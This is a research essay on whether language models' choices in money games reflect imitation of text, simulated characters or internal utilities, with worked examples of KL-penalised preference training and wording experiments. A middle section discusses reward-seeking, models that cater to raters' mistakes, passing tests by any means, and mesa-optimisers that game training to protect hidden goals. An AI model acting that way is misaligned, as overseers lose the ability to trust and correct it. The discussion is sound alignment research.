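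One way to investigate this is to change the character the model plays. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Google's Gemma-3-27B. The researchers ran the model with each of 15 character descriptions and with none, and fitted a separate set of utilities over the same 500 tasks each time. The results varied enough for them to group the characters into clusters and choose six whose preferences differed from each other and from the default Assistant's. This counts against a utility reading in which the network has one fixed set of preferences over tasks. It doesn't refute every utility reading, because a network whose single goal was to follow the prompt would also play each part.

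Models don't always play an assigned character faithfully. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), researchers assigned characters to several models, had the models write posts and comments, and trained a classifier to identify the character from the text. Across 43 characters, the classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing. So the characters clearly affected the writing. But a classifier might recognise a nurse because she mentions hospitals, which wouldn't tell us how she would divide money.

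### Objections to the character reading

If the Assistant appears in almost every conversation, it may be the only stable agent there is, and it then seems pedantic to insist that the preferences belong to the Assistant and not to the model. Shanahan and colleagues partly accept this, saying that once a model can send emails or use a bank account, the difference between playing someone who acts for himself and really acting for oneself looks "a little moot". The difference would probably matter little to a supplier who had lost money to the Assistant.

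The difference still affects how we should expect the model to behave when the prompt changes. If a dislike of inequality belongs only to the Assistant character, a user may remove it by getting the model to play a ruthless trader. If it belongs to the network, it should persist in the new role, perhaps making the trader unusually easy to bargain with. So the objection holds for a model that never leaves its usual role, but users often push models out of that role, sometimes unintentionally.

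A more serious worry is that heavy reinforcement learning could create goals that no character in the training text had. Networks that started from random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so their goal-directed play doesn't come from imitating a character. A chat model trained long enough on tasks with automatic rewards might likewise develop goals of its own, such as passing tests by any available means.

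Marks and colleagues reply that training a chat model starts from a network that already has flexible machinery for simulating people with goals, rather than from random settings. Adapting this machinery is probably easier than building something new, just as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. Most of the training also rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that their account didn't predict behaviour any worse during 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially. However, they expect part of their argument to weaken as training grows. In *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the work, Anthropic also says it is less confident that the account will hold in future.

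Training might gradually change the Assistant, without ever replacing it, until it no longer resembled anyone in the original training text. "Imitation" would then describe where its preferences came from but would be a poor guide to what it would do next. This seems more likely than a hidden agent with different goals pretending to be the Assistant, and harder to detect, because there would be no sudden change to look for.

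### What each reading predicts

The table shows what each reading predicts when one thing changes for a model that presses Ana's button four times in the original game. Here the imitation reading covers reciting results and matching distributions, while the character reading covers simulating a person with motives. "New wording" means a paraphrase that keeps the payoffs, roles and social situation the same. The character and utility readings both involve a calculation, so changing the payoffs doesn't separate them, but changing the persona can, unless the model's utility also rewards playing its assigned part.

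| What changes | Imitation reading | Character reading | Utility reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payoff: each press gives Ben $18 instead of $8 | Stays near four, or moves to another familiar number such as five | Falls to two, if the character wants equal shares | Falls to two, if the internal utility favours equal shares |
| New persona: the prompt describes Ana as a miser | Follows common text about misers, and becomes erratic in unfamiliar games | Falls to zero, with miserly choices in other games too | Stays at four, unless playing the miser itself has utility |
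| New wording: a paraphrase of the same game | May change if the new words are common in different kinds of text | Stays at four, unless the words suggest a different character | Stays at four, apart from random variation |

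## What preference training changes in an imitator

We can calculate the best result that the usual form of preference training could reach, but we can't tell from it alone whether the model is imitating preferences or maximising utility. The result is the base model with its probabilities reweighted, which seems to favour the imitation reading, though the same probabilities also describe a noisy utility maximiser.

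### Trading reward against imitation

Let π0(x) be the probability that the base model gives answer x to a certain prompt, and let r(x) be the reward model's score for that answer. (In practice, π0 is usually the model after fine-tuning on example dialogues.) Training looks for new probabilities π(x) that maximise

J(π) = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π0(x)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the new probabilities match the old ones and positive otherwise. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away, so a high β keeps the model close to where it started.

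As Korbak, Perez and Buckley show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), this problem has an exact solution. To find it, we can write r(x) as β · log exp(r(x)/β), which lets us combine the two sums:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / [π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)] ).

The product in square brackets would be a set of probabilities if it added up to one. Let Z be its total over all possible answers. Dividing by Z gives

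π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π*(x)).

Training can't change Z, which depends only on the base model, the rewards and β. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. So J is highest when the model's probabilities equal π*.

Suppose a base model plays the dictator game with $100 and gives only three answers. The numbers below are invented, with β = 0.5.

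| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward/β) | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Give a fifth | 0.2 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.08 |
| Give half | 0.3 | 2 | 16.38 | 0.89 |

The average gift rises from $19 to about $46, so reweighting alone could turn a rather stingy imitator into a generous one. The new average is close to what the Llama model gave in the opening case, but that is a coincidence.

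The tuned model still keeps everything about once in 37 runs, although that answer has the lowest score. Its average reward is 1.87, and the penalty for its KL divergence of 0.82 is 0.41, so J is about 1.46. A model that always gave half would get the full reward of 2, but the penalty for its KL divergence of 1.20 would be 0.60, so J would be only 1.40.

The reward model scores text, not payoffs. It would give "I'd keep it all" a low score whether the sum was $100 or $1 million. Two answers with the same payoffs can also score differently. Suppose some of the base model's answers that keep everything include a polite explanation that the other player has no claim to the money. If these answers account for 0.1 of the original 0.5 probability of keeping everything, and score 1.5 instead of 0, the tuned model keeps everything in 12% of runs instead of 3%. An economist who saw only the payoffs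 might conclude that this model was greedier, but the difference comes from the reward model scoring polite answers higher.

### Training as a filter

Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian inference, a way of updating beliefs on new evidence. The base model supplies the prior probabilities, and exp(r(x)/β) acts as the evidence. In the example, the base model's odds of giving half against keeping everything are 0.3 to 0.5, or 0.6. The evidence favours giving half by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Multiplying the two gives the tuned model's odds, about 33 to 1.

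We could get the same result without training the network. Suppose the base model answers the prompt 1,000 times, and a judge approves every even split, 13.5% of the gifts of a fifth and 1.8% of the answers that keep everything. (These rates are exp(r/β) divided by its highest value.) On average, the judge approves 300 even splits, 27 gifts of a fifth and 9 answers that keep everything. Of these 336 answers, 89% are even splits, 8% are gifts of a fifth and 3% keep everything. This requires the judge, but not the model producing the answers, to have some view about fairness.

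This is the best mathematical case for the imitation reading, and it also explains why some human patterns might survive the training. If two answers have the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the base model. So if raters don't care whether a gift is $40 or $50, the tuned model should choose between those amounts in the proportion expected from human text. If the base model is a mixture of characters, as in the persona selection model, the update also gives more weight to characters whose answers score well.

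Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for preference training. Without the KL penalty, maximising reward damages the model's text, while other methods that match a target distribution get comparable results without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that preference training succeeds because it matches a target distribution. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), also shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching. This is a good argument about why the text stays fluent and varied, but a weaker one about what the network computes, because a network could match the target distribution by imitating people or by evaluating outcomes.

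### The same model as a noisy maximiser

Now define a utility for each answer,

u(x) = r(x) + β · log π0(x).

Dividing the utility by β and taking the exponential gives π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β), which is the weight in the solution above. So π* is exactly the random-utility formula with noise λ = β. In the example, the utilities are −0.35 for keeping everything, 0.20 for giving a fifth and 1.40 for giving half. A noisy chooser with these utilities picks the three options with probabilities 0.03, 0.08 and 0.89.

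Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove the corresponding result for token scores: adding random Gumbel noise to each score and choosing the token with the highest total gives exactly the language model's probabilities. They treat whether the scores are stable preferences as something to test.

The utility in our example combines what raters reward with what the base model was already likely to write. If all three answers had the same reward, u would depend only on π0, and the model would seem to prefer keeping everything because the base model wrote that most often.

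This is why choice frequencies at a single prompt can't distinguish the readings. An untuned imitator whose training text contained the three answers in proportions of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.89 would behave the same way as the tuned model. A network that calculated how equal the shares were and chose noisily among the answers would too.

If the base model is public, we can at least separate the reward from the prior. Training raised the odds of giving half against keeping everything from 0.6 to about 33, a factor of e⁴, and multiplying the exponent by β recovers the reward difference of 2. We can therefore work out which answers training favoured and by how much, assuming it reached the optimum, but not whether the network now produces those answers out of habit or because it evaluates the split.

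### What the theorem leaves open

Real training only approximates π*. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent the optimum, and that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in real training runs. They also cite two projects in which raters agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons, so the reward model, r(x), can hardly be called any one person's utility function. A tuned model may also exploit the reward model's mistakes by producing answers that score well but that no rater would like.

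The theorem gives the best answer probabilities only for prompts in the training set, because the training objective averages over those prompts. If the set contains no dictator games, every way of playing them does equally well on the objective. How the model splits $100 then depends on how it generalises from other prompts. It might have learned phrases that raters like, a considerate character, or an internal utility that falls as shares become less equal. The theorem is therefore least informative about the games that economists use, unless developers happened to train on them.

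Even for prompts in the training set, the theorem describes probabilities, not the computation that produces them. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, approximate π* without changing the language model. They train a separate network to predict future reward, run several attempts at a task in parallel, and repeatedly drop the unpromising attempts and copy the better ones. In simulated shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, this method beat ordinary prompting and, with enough computation, baselines that retrained a model with reinforcement learning. Here the reward prediction happens outside the language model, where it can be inspected. After ordinary preference training, the language model might perform a similar evaluation internally, or it might perform none.

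Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, write that a base model could be a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks a human to simulate, a predictor of the world, or an agent with its own goals. They suggest that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one way to condition a predictor, much as a prompt does. But they are unsure whether models trained with RLHF are best understood as predictors. Their caution seems justified, because training could produce the same probabilities as conditioning and still change how the network computes them.

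The imitation reading also depends on the size of β. With β = 2, the tuned probabilities in the example are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, which are fairly close to the base model's. With β = 0.1, the model gives half more than 99.99% of the time, and it would do much the same if the base model had quite different probabilities. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite examples from translation, summarisation and dialogue in which the text became less fluent and more repetitive.

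At that point, describing the optimum as a reweighted imitator isn't very helpful. The base model still matters in practice, because training can only reward answers the model produces, and the first ones come from the base model. Some recipes for reinforcement learning on maths and code leave out the penalty, so this limit is relevant to real training.

### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

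Suppose that training rewards even splits for long enough that a network starts to pursue a goal. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this goal usually won't be reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

Turner's main example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action or, in his words, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". While the robot is tidying up, those computations are probably about rubbish, such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". Later the robot may learn that the button delivers reward, but it still has no reason to press it, because its training has given it goals about rubbish. Pressing the button might even change those goals so that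 the robot stopped tidying, which would be a reason not to press it.

Turner disputes the objection that training, because it selects for models that get a lot of reward, should eventually produce models that want reward. His counterexample is that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people have that as their main goal. He adds that selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always comes with reward. If every rewarded answer is an even split, a model that writes "50" from habit, one that dislikes inequality and one that wants high scores do equally well.

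The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagrees in the discussion under Turner's essay. He argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. He also thinks the comparison with people is weak evidence, because a lot goes on in human brains besides learning from reward.

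Lukas Finnveden points out there that a model trained on human feedback, such as a chat model, can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the person will rate highest. Raters make mistakes, and they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. So the best answer to the task often differs slightly from the highest-rated one, and whenever it does, a model that predicts its raters has the advantage.

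Steve Byrnes and Richard Ngo defend part of Turner's view. Byrnes argues that an agent might come to like finishing the task, getting reward, or both, and that details of the training method can favour one goal even if another earns slightly more reward. Ngo adds that a network may pick up other goals before training reaches its optimum. These replies seem right, but they make reward-seeking uncertain rather than unlikely.

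In a 2023 note, Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without using a model of the world to plan ahead. He also says he hasn't analysed training that starts from a language model. This omission matters here because Turner's robot begins training with no information about reward, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about reward, raters and reinforcement learning. If it has some tendency to consider what a rater would like, training could strengthen that tendency from the start.

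The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern takes the opposite view to Turner for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the disagreement. Neither side has produced a decisive proof or experiment for preference-trained chat models.

Even if Turner is right, the utility reading could still hold, because it only requires the network to have some internal utility that it acts to raise. He expects agents to end up optimising something that went along with reward during training, which for a chat model could be equal shares. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, meaning an optimiser produced by another optimisation process. Its goal may differ from the reward that shaped it, and in the worst case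 it understands how the training works and earns high scores to protect that goal.

In the same discussion, one of the paper's writers objects that their argument already included Turner's main point, because the idea of a network deceiving its training process makes sense only if reward merely strengthens existing computations. Turner answers that the paper calls reward an "objective", which encourages the mistake he is trying to correct. They disagree largely about wording, and both accept that a trained network's goal, if it has one, need not match its reward.

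An experimenter could try to distinguish a dislike of inequality from a desire for high scores by telling the model that this test gives its highest score for keeping all $100. A model that wanted high scores would keep the money, while one that disliked inequality might split it anyway. But an obedient model would probably read the statement as an instruction to keep the money, so the result would be clear only if the model split the money.

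### The same model before and after training

Few published experiments compare a model's economic choices before and after preference training. The largest is *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart describe as the first systematic comparison of its kind. They tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a tuned version from the same developer, on how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions by people in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated two-player games.

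For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They then measured how well these probabilities correlated with what people did. After they excluded pairs that gave unusable or uninformative answers, the base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 comparisons.

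The pattern reversed in one-off decisions. Tuned models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The longer games showed signs of the same reversal. In bargaining, tuned models did better in the first round by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models did better from the second round onwards by 82 to 4. The first-round margins were much smaller in negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), so most of the evidence for a reversal within longer games comes from bargaining.

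Shapira and colleagues explain the results with the formula for π*. Raters approve of cooperative and fair behaviour, so training gives more weight to it and less to bluffing and retaliation, which people often resort to in longer games. This explanation fits the later rounds better than the one-shot games, where the tuned models were closer to Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither player could gain by switching alone. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players defect at equilibrium, which a rater looking for kindness would be unlikely to reward. "Normative" in the paper's title seems to cover both what people approve of and what game theory recommends, even though these can be opposites.

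The tuned models had usually been fine-tuned on example answers as well as preference-trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. It also measures how well models predict people, not how generous the models are, because a model could double the probability it assigns to every generous choice without changing the correlation.

Prompt format also matters. When Shapira and colleagues replaced a structured ending with looser text, the share of probability that base models put on valid choices fell from about 90% to below 10%. However, format alone doesn't seem to explain the base models' advantage in the long games, since they still won by about five to one when both models in a pair received the same prompt.

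Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, studied how models themselves make choices about risk. They gave each model a 13-question survey from personal finance, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks, and asked it to answer with a neutral, aggressive or cautious attitude to risk. The models also chose between pairs of lotteries. Wang, Li and Chen fitted many kinds of utility function to these choices with a random-utility model, then checked how often the best one predicted new choices.

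| Model | Neutral score | Aggressive score | Cautious score | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 82.7% |

With neutral prompts, the preference-tuned "Instruct" models from Meta and Alibaba were slightly more cautious than their base models. They were also far easier to steer. The gap between the aggressive and cautious scores was about 27 points for the tuned Llama, compared with 10 for its base model. This larger gap is consistent with the character reading, because a model that has learned to play an assigned part should change its answers more when the part changes. But it could also mean that tuned models follow instructions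 better.

The rise from 69.6% to 93.9% could mean that tuning gives a model a utility function, or that it makes the model's answers less random. If a model picks its preferred option in 73% of runs, no utility function can predict its individual choices more than 73% of the time, however well the function describes its preferences. Training that multiplies the odds in favour of one answer tends to raise that limit, whether or not the network evaluates anything.

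Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to match a utility function with a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices then matched the target closely. So training can teach a model the pattern of choices that a given utility function describes. However, their target came from the utility function itself, while preference training relies on people's ratings of text.

The evidence on reasoning-focused reinforcement learning is even thinner. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the DeepSeek model was the hardest to fit, with 60.1% accuracy, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. They suggest that reasoning models follow a more complicated decision process. But DeepSeek made this model by training Llama's base model on text written by a larger reasoning model that had been through reinforcement learning. The smaller model learned only by imitation, so its results can't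 show how reinforcement learning changes a model's choices. A better test would be to give one model the same money games before and after training it on maths and code with automatic rewards.

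## How rewording a prompt could tell the two readings apart

An imitator and a noisy utility maximiser can give the same answers with the same probabilities on any one prompt, but their answers may differ when an experimenter rewords the prompt and keeps the payoffs the same. If a model's utility depends only on payoffs, rewording does not change the value of any option. Rewording can still change an imitator's answers, because they depend on which human texts the prompt makes likely.

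### Four kinds of change

Suppose a prompt asks a model to either give each player $50 or keep $80 and give the other player $20. An experimenter can change this prompt in four ways.

| Change | Example | If utility depends only on payoffs | If the model imitates text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form (letter case, option order, labels) | The options swap places, or have the labels 1 and 2 instead of A and B | Choices stay the same | Choices shift if people choose differently in texts with that format |
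| Paraphrase | "Which do you choose?" becomes "Which would you go for?" | Choices stay the same | Choices shift if the new words are common in different kinds of text |
| Reframing | The players are business partners dividing a profit | Choices stay the same | Choices move towards what people write about business partners |
| Changed payoffs | The unequal option pays the model $140 instead of $80 | The unequal option becomes more popular, if the model values its own money | Choices shift only if people write differently about such amounts |

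A model that simulates a character would respond to new payoffs much as a utility maximiser would.

The boundaries between these kinds are not always clear. "You have $100 to divide" and "There is $100 to divide" look like paraphrases, but the first suggests that the money already belongs to the model, which many people would think relevant. In a clearer case, Einwiller and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so a utility over payoffs can't explain the difference.

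The effects of rewording a prompt are easy to overinterpret. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines robustness as an unchanged distribution of actions whenever the payoffs are unchanged. It estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more when the game is about sharing with friends than when it is about business. The estimate comes from rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not from a new experiment. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that the models are inconsistent, because a person can consistently cooperate more with friends than with business contacts.

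Some rewordings also add information. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that adding explicit numerical payoffs to a realistic story moved models towards self-interested play. On the imitation reading, this happens because the numbers make the prompt look more like a game theory textbook. A utility maximiser might also change its choice, because the story alone left it to guess the payoffs. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by stating the payoffs in every version.

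### The same rewards with a different wording

The dictator game with three possible gifts shows how large a wording effect could be. Under the first wording, the base model kept everything half the time, and training raised the rate of even splits from 30% to 89%. Now suppose a second wording resembles texts in which people usually keep the money, while the rewards stay at 0, 1 and 2 and β stays at 0.5.

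| Answer | Base probability | Base probability × exp(reward/β) | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Give a fifth | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Give half | 0.03 | 1.64 | 0.56 |

The tuned model now gives half only 56% of the time, and its average gift falls from about $46 to about $30. A chooser with fixed utilities for the three payoffs would have given half 89% of the time under both wordings.

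The formula also predicts the size of the shift. If w stands for the wording, then

log [π\*(half | w) / π\*(keep | w)] = log [π0(half | w) / π0(keep | w)] + [r(half) − r(keep)] / β.

The left side is the tuned model's log-odds of giving half rather than keeping everything. The last term is 4 for both wordings. The base model's log-odds are −0.51 for the first wording and −3.42 for the second, so the tuned model's are 3.49 and 0.58. The gap between the wordings is 2.91 both before and after training.

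We could try many wordings and plot the tuned model's log-odds against the base model's. A perfectly reweighted imitator would produce a line with a slope of 1, and a model whose utility depended only on payoffs would produce a flat line. This assumes that training reached its optimum for these prompts and that the reward model scored an answer the same way under every wording. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, so a real imitator's slope could differ noticeably from 1.

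Comparing the percentages of each answer can hide the effect of rewording. With β = 0.1, the tuned model gives half almost every time under either wording, although the gap in log-odds is still 2.91. It is therefore better to use the model's probabilities, if they are available, and to test choices where those probabilities are close to even.

### How much wording matters in practice

Older studies found that small changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's scores. Sclar and colleagues varied only separators, letter case and spacing, and measured how much scores varied, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) puts the largest variation in that work at 76%. Mizrahi and colleagues ran 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompts changed which models performed best. In a test by Cao and colleagues,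 Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 45 points higher with its best.

Some of this may have been due to scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. They attributed much of the reported prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring methods that reject correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. The same error could occur in a money game if the scoring program accepts "50" but discards "half each".

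Newer models are still sensitive to changes in the prompt, but more to typing errors than to paraphrases. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points on average across six multiple-choice tests, while the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Across the models, changes to the prompt accounted for up to half of the variance in performance. This is an upper bound because each prompt ran only once, so some of the variation could be random.

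All these tests have correct answers, so we can't learn much about preferences from them. A model optimising only for correct answers could still fail because a typo made it misinterpret the question.

Evidence from social choices is more relevant. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that models cooperated least when their character was described in a table, and that this held against all four fixed opponents. The researchers regard the formats as equivalent in meaning. If they are, format alone changed behaviour in a social game, which counts against the models optimising a utility function over payoffs. Moralised instructions also raised cooperation with the payoffs held fixed, but this is weaker evidence because the instructions reframe the choice.

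Comparing reframings with paraphrases helps to show how much of an effect comes from meaning. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two in three small open models, using moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. Retelling the scenario to stress a different value reversed between 36% and 47% of decisions, depending on the model, while plain paraphrases reversed between 18% and 22%. Even the paraphrase figure is high, which may be partly because some of the models were close to indifferent between the options. Most of Llama's reversals under paraphrase shifted the probability of either option by less than 15 points. Most of Mistral's and Qwen's involved larger shifts, which are harder to explain by indifference.

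A borderline case is the change from "80% chance of success" to "20% chance of not succeeding". The facts and payoffs are the same, but the second version draws attention to failure. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried both versions on seven models in 240 scenarios, such as whether to accept a treatment or make an investment. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. The rest of the changes were to or from "uncertain". This looks more like a small push across a threshold than a reversal of preferences.

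*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a bigger reversal, in which models chose the same option in 4.3% of answers to one version of a decision and 68.8% of answers to a logically equivalent version. The study compared two fixed wordings, so its results don't show whether the logic of the second version or a few of its words caused the change.

### A case where paraphrases made little difference

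*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 285 prompts in which a fragile object and a person or animal at little risk face the same event. In one, rain falls on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model has to choose which it would move under an awning first. Four human raters always chose the object. The models, at their lowest thinking settings, chose the person or animal in 7% to 79% of answers.

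The paraphrase check on this benchmark, ProtectionBench, dates from October 2026. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was told to rewrite every prompt but keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the options. Two other models independently judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either judge rejected on any criterion, leaving 262. Four models each answered every remaining prompt four times.

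| Model | Chose the person or animal, original | Chose the person or animal, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% |

None of the changes was statistically significant. DeepSeek's 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 0.3, which rules out a large effect, but Jev's runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so a large effect remains possible. The paraphrases may also have been worded too ordinarily to tell the two readings apart. Romanou and colleagues suggest that rewriting by a language model can standardise the language, and an imitator would probably not change its answer if the new prompt was as ordinary as the old one.

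The models did respond when the consequences changed. One set of controls replaced the person or animal with a sturdy object, and another put the person or animal in real danger. In these controls, the nine models tested chose the side facing the greater harm at least 85% of the time. So their choices depended on the consequences and changed little when the prompt was paraphrased, as a utility maximiser's should.

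But an imitator could have learned the same pattern. People write "lives before property" in many ways, so a model that had learned the maxim would apply it under almost any wording. Li and colleagues found that when they inserted a sentence of this kind into a model's partly written reasoning, it chose the person or animal 19 to 38 points more often. Base versions of Qwen3.5 also chose the person or animal about as often as the tuned versions did (28% against 32% for one size, and 33% against 37% for another), so the habit doesn't seem to come from preference training. The contrast with the human raters suggests that the models follow what people write more than what people do, but the contrast is less striking than it looks because the researchers selected the scenes partly based on reviewers' preference for saving the object.

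### Estimating the switching point

To measure wording effects on a preference, we need to vary the payoffs and the words together. Let the model choose between $50 for each player and an unequal option that gives it $50 + s and the other player $20. The experimenter varies s and repeats every value under many wordings. For wording w, we can then fit

log-odds of the equal split = (a + c_w) − (b + d_w) · s.

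Here a and b describe the average effect of the payoffs, c_w is the effect of the wording, and d_w is the interaction, which lets the wording change how strongly the model responds to money. The switching point, where the model chooses each option half the time, is

s\*_w = (a + c_w) / (b + d_w).

Suppose a model's utility is its own payoff minus half of any lead it has over the other player. The equal split has a utility of 50. The unequal option gives the model 50 + s and the other player 20, so its utility is 50 + s − ½(30 + s), or 35 + s/2. The difference is 15 − s/2, so the model switches to the unequal option at s = 30. Dividing the difference by a noise parameter of λ = 5 gives the log-odds of choosing the equal split, 3 − 0.1s.

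A confusing wording might double the noise, making the log-odds 1.5 − 0.05s. A wording that resembles texts in which people are greedier might make them 2 − 0.1s. The greedy wording would move the switching point from 30 to 20, while the confusing one would leave it at 30. But at s = 0, the original wording would give equal splits 95% of the time, the greedy one 88% and the confusing one 82%, so an experimenter who tested only s = 0 would think the confusing wording had changed the preference most.

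A wording effect or an interaction is evidence against a utility over payoffs only if the switching point moves, because the confusing wording also produces both effects. The analysis should treat the wordings as a sample from all possible wordings, as it would treat human participants, so that one odd sentence doesn't determine the result.

The remaining step is to check whether the base model's probabilities predict the movements, by estimating the relationship on half of the wordings and testing it on the other half. Earlier work cited in *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) gives some reason for pessimism. In that work, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, hardly helped to identify the paraphrases that led to the worst answers. But that is the probability of the prompt, whereas this test uses the probability of each answer given the prompt.

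Base models can also be hard to test because they don't reliably answer in the required format. In Chun and Elkins's experiment on rule-based decisions, one base model failed to follow the format 68.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for tuned models. An experimenter could avoid this problem by writing the game as a document that ends just before the choice and comparing only the probabilities of the two valid answers. The model from immediately before preference training is a better comparison than the base model, if the developer has published it.

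### Safeguards, and the closest experiments so far

The experimenter has to check that the model understood the game. For example, Jev's frequent choice of the person or animal on ProtectionBench looked like a strong preference. When Li and colleagues asked it about the risks in eight of the scenes, it wrongly rated the object as low-risk in 39 of 64 conversations. It chose the person or animal in all 39. When it rated the object as high-risk, it chose the object in 23 of 25 conversations. Several other models judged the risks correctly and still chose the person or animal.

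In a money game, the comprehension check could ask what each player receives under each option. It should run in separate conversations, because asking can change the model's choice. When Li and colleagues removed the conclusion from one model's earlier answers about risk, the model chose the object about 16 points less often.

Comparing two wordings also requires many runs of each. Ten runs per wording, as in the study by Einwiller and colleagues, can be enough to estimate average generosity across many wordings. But if a model makes a choice about half the time, chance alone can make its rate over ten runs differ by more than 40 percentage points between two wordings. With 1,000 runs each, the margin is about 4 points.

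Paraphrases need independent checks like those on ProtectionBench, and preferably people should write some of the paraphrases. Human subjects should also play under the same wordings. Otherwise we couldn't tell a quirk of the model from a difference in meaning that any reader would notice.

Nobody appears to have run the whole design, with varied payoffs, checked paraphrases, a base model and human subjects. Such a study may exist, since papers on this subject appear often, but the closest known designs each lack at least one of these parts. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) crossed several games with several stories and found that the game's structure had little effect on GPT-3.5's choices compared with the story. According to *Framing the Game* (2025), GPT-4 relied mainly on the structure in the 2023 study. However, the stories reframed the games rather than paraphrasing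 them, so a shift in choices between stories has several possible explanations.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closer for the dictator game, using pots from $5 to $15 and several equivalent wordings for each. But it was designed to study emotion, and it varied only the size of the pot, so a model that always answered "half" would look perfectly consistent.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments. Five commercial models played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, covering every combination of ten payoff scales, five languages and four pairings of "cooperative" and "selfish" characters. Each payoff scale multiplied every penalty by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard theory this only changes the units, so behaviour should stay the same. But cooperation changed substantially,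 often in opposite directions for different models.

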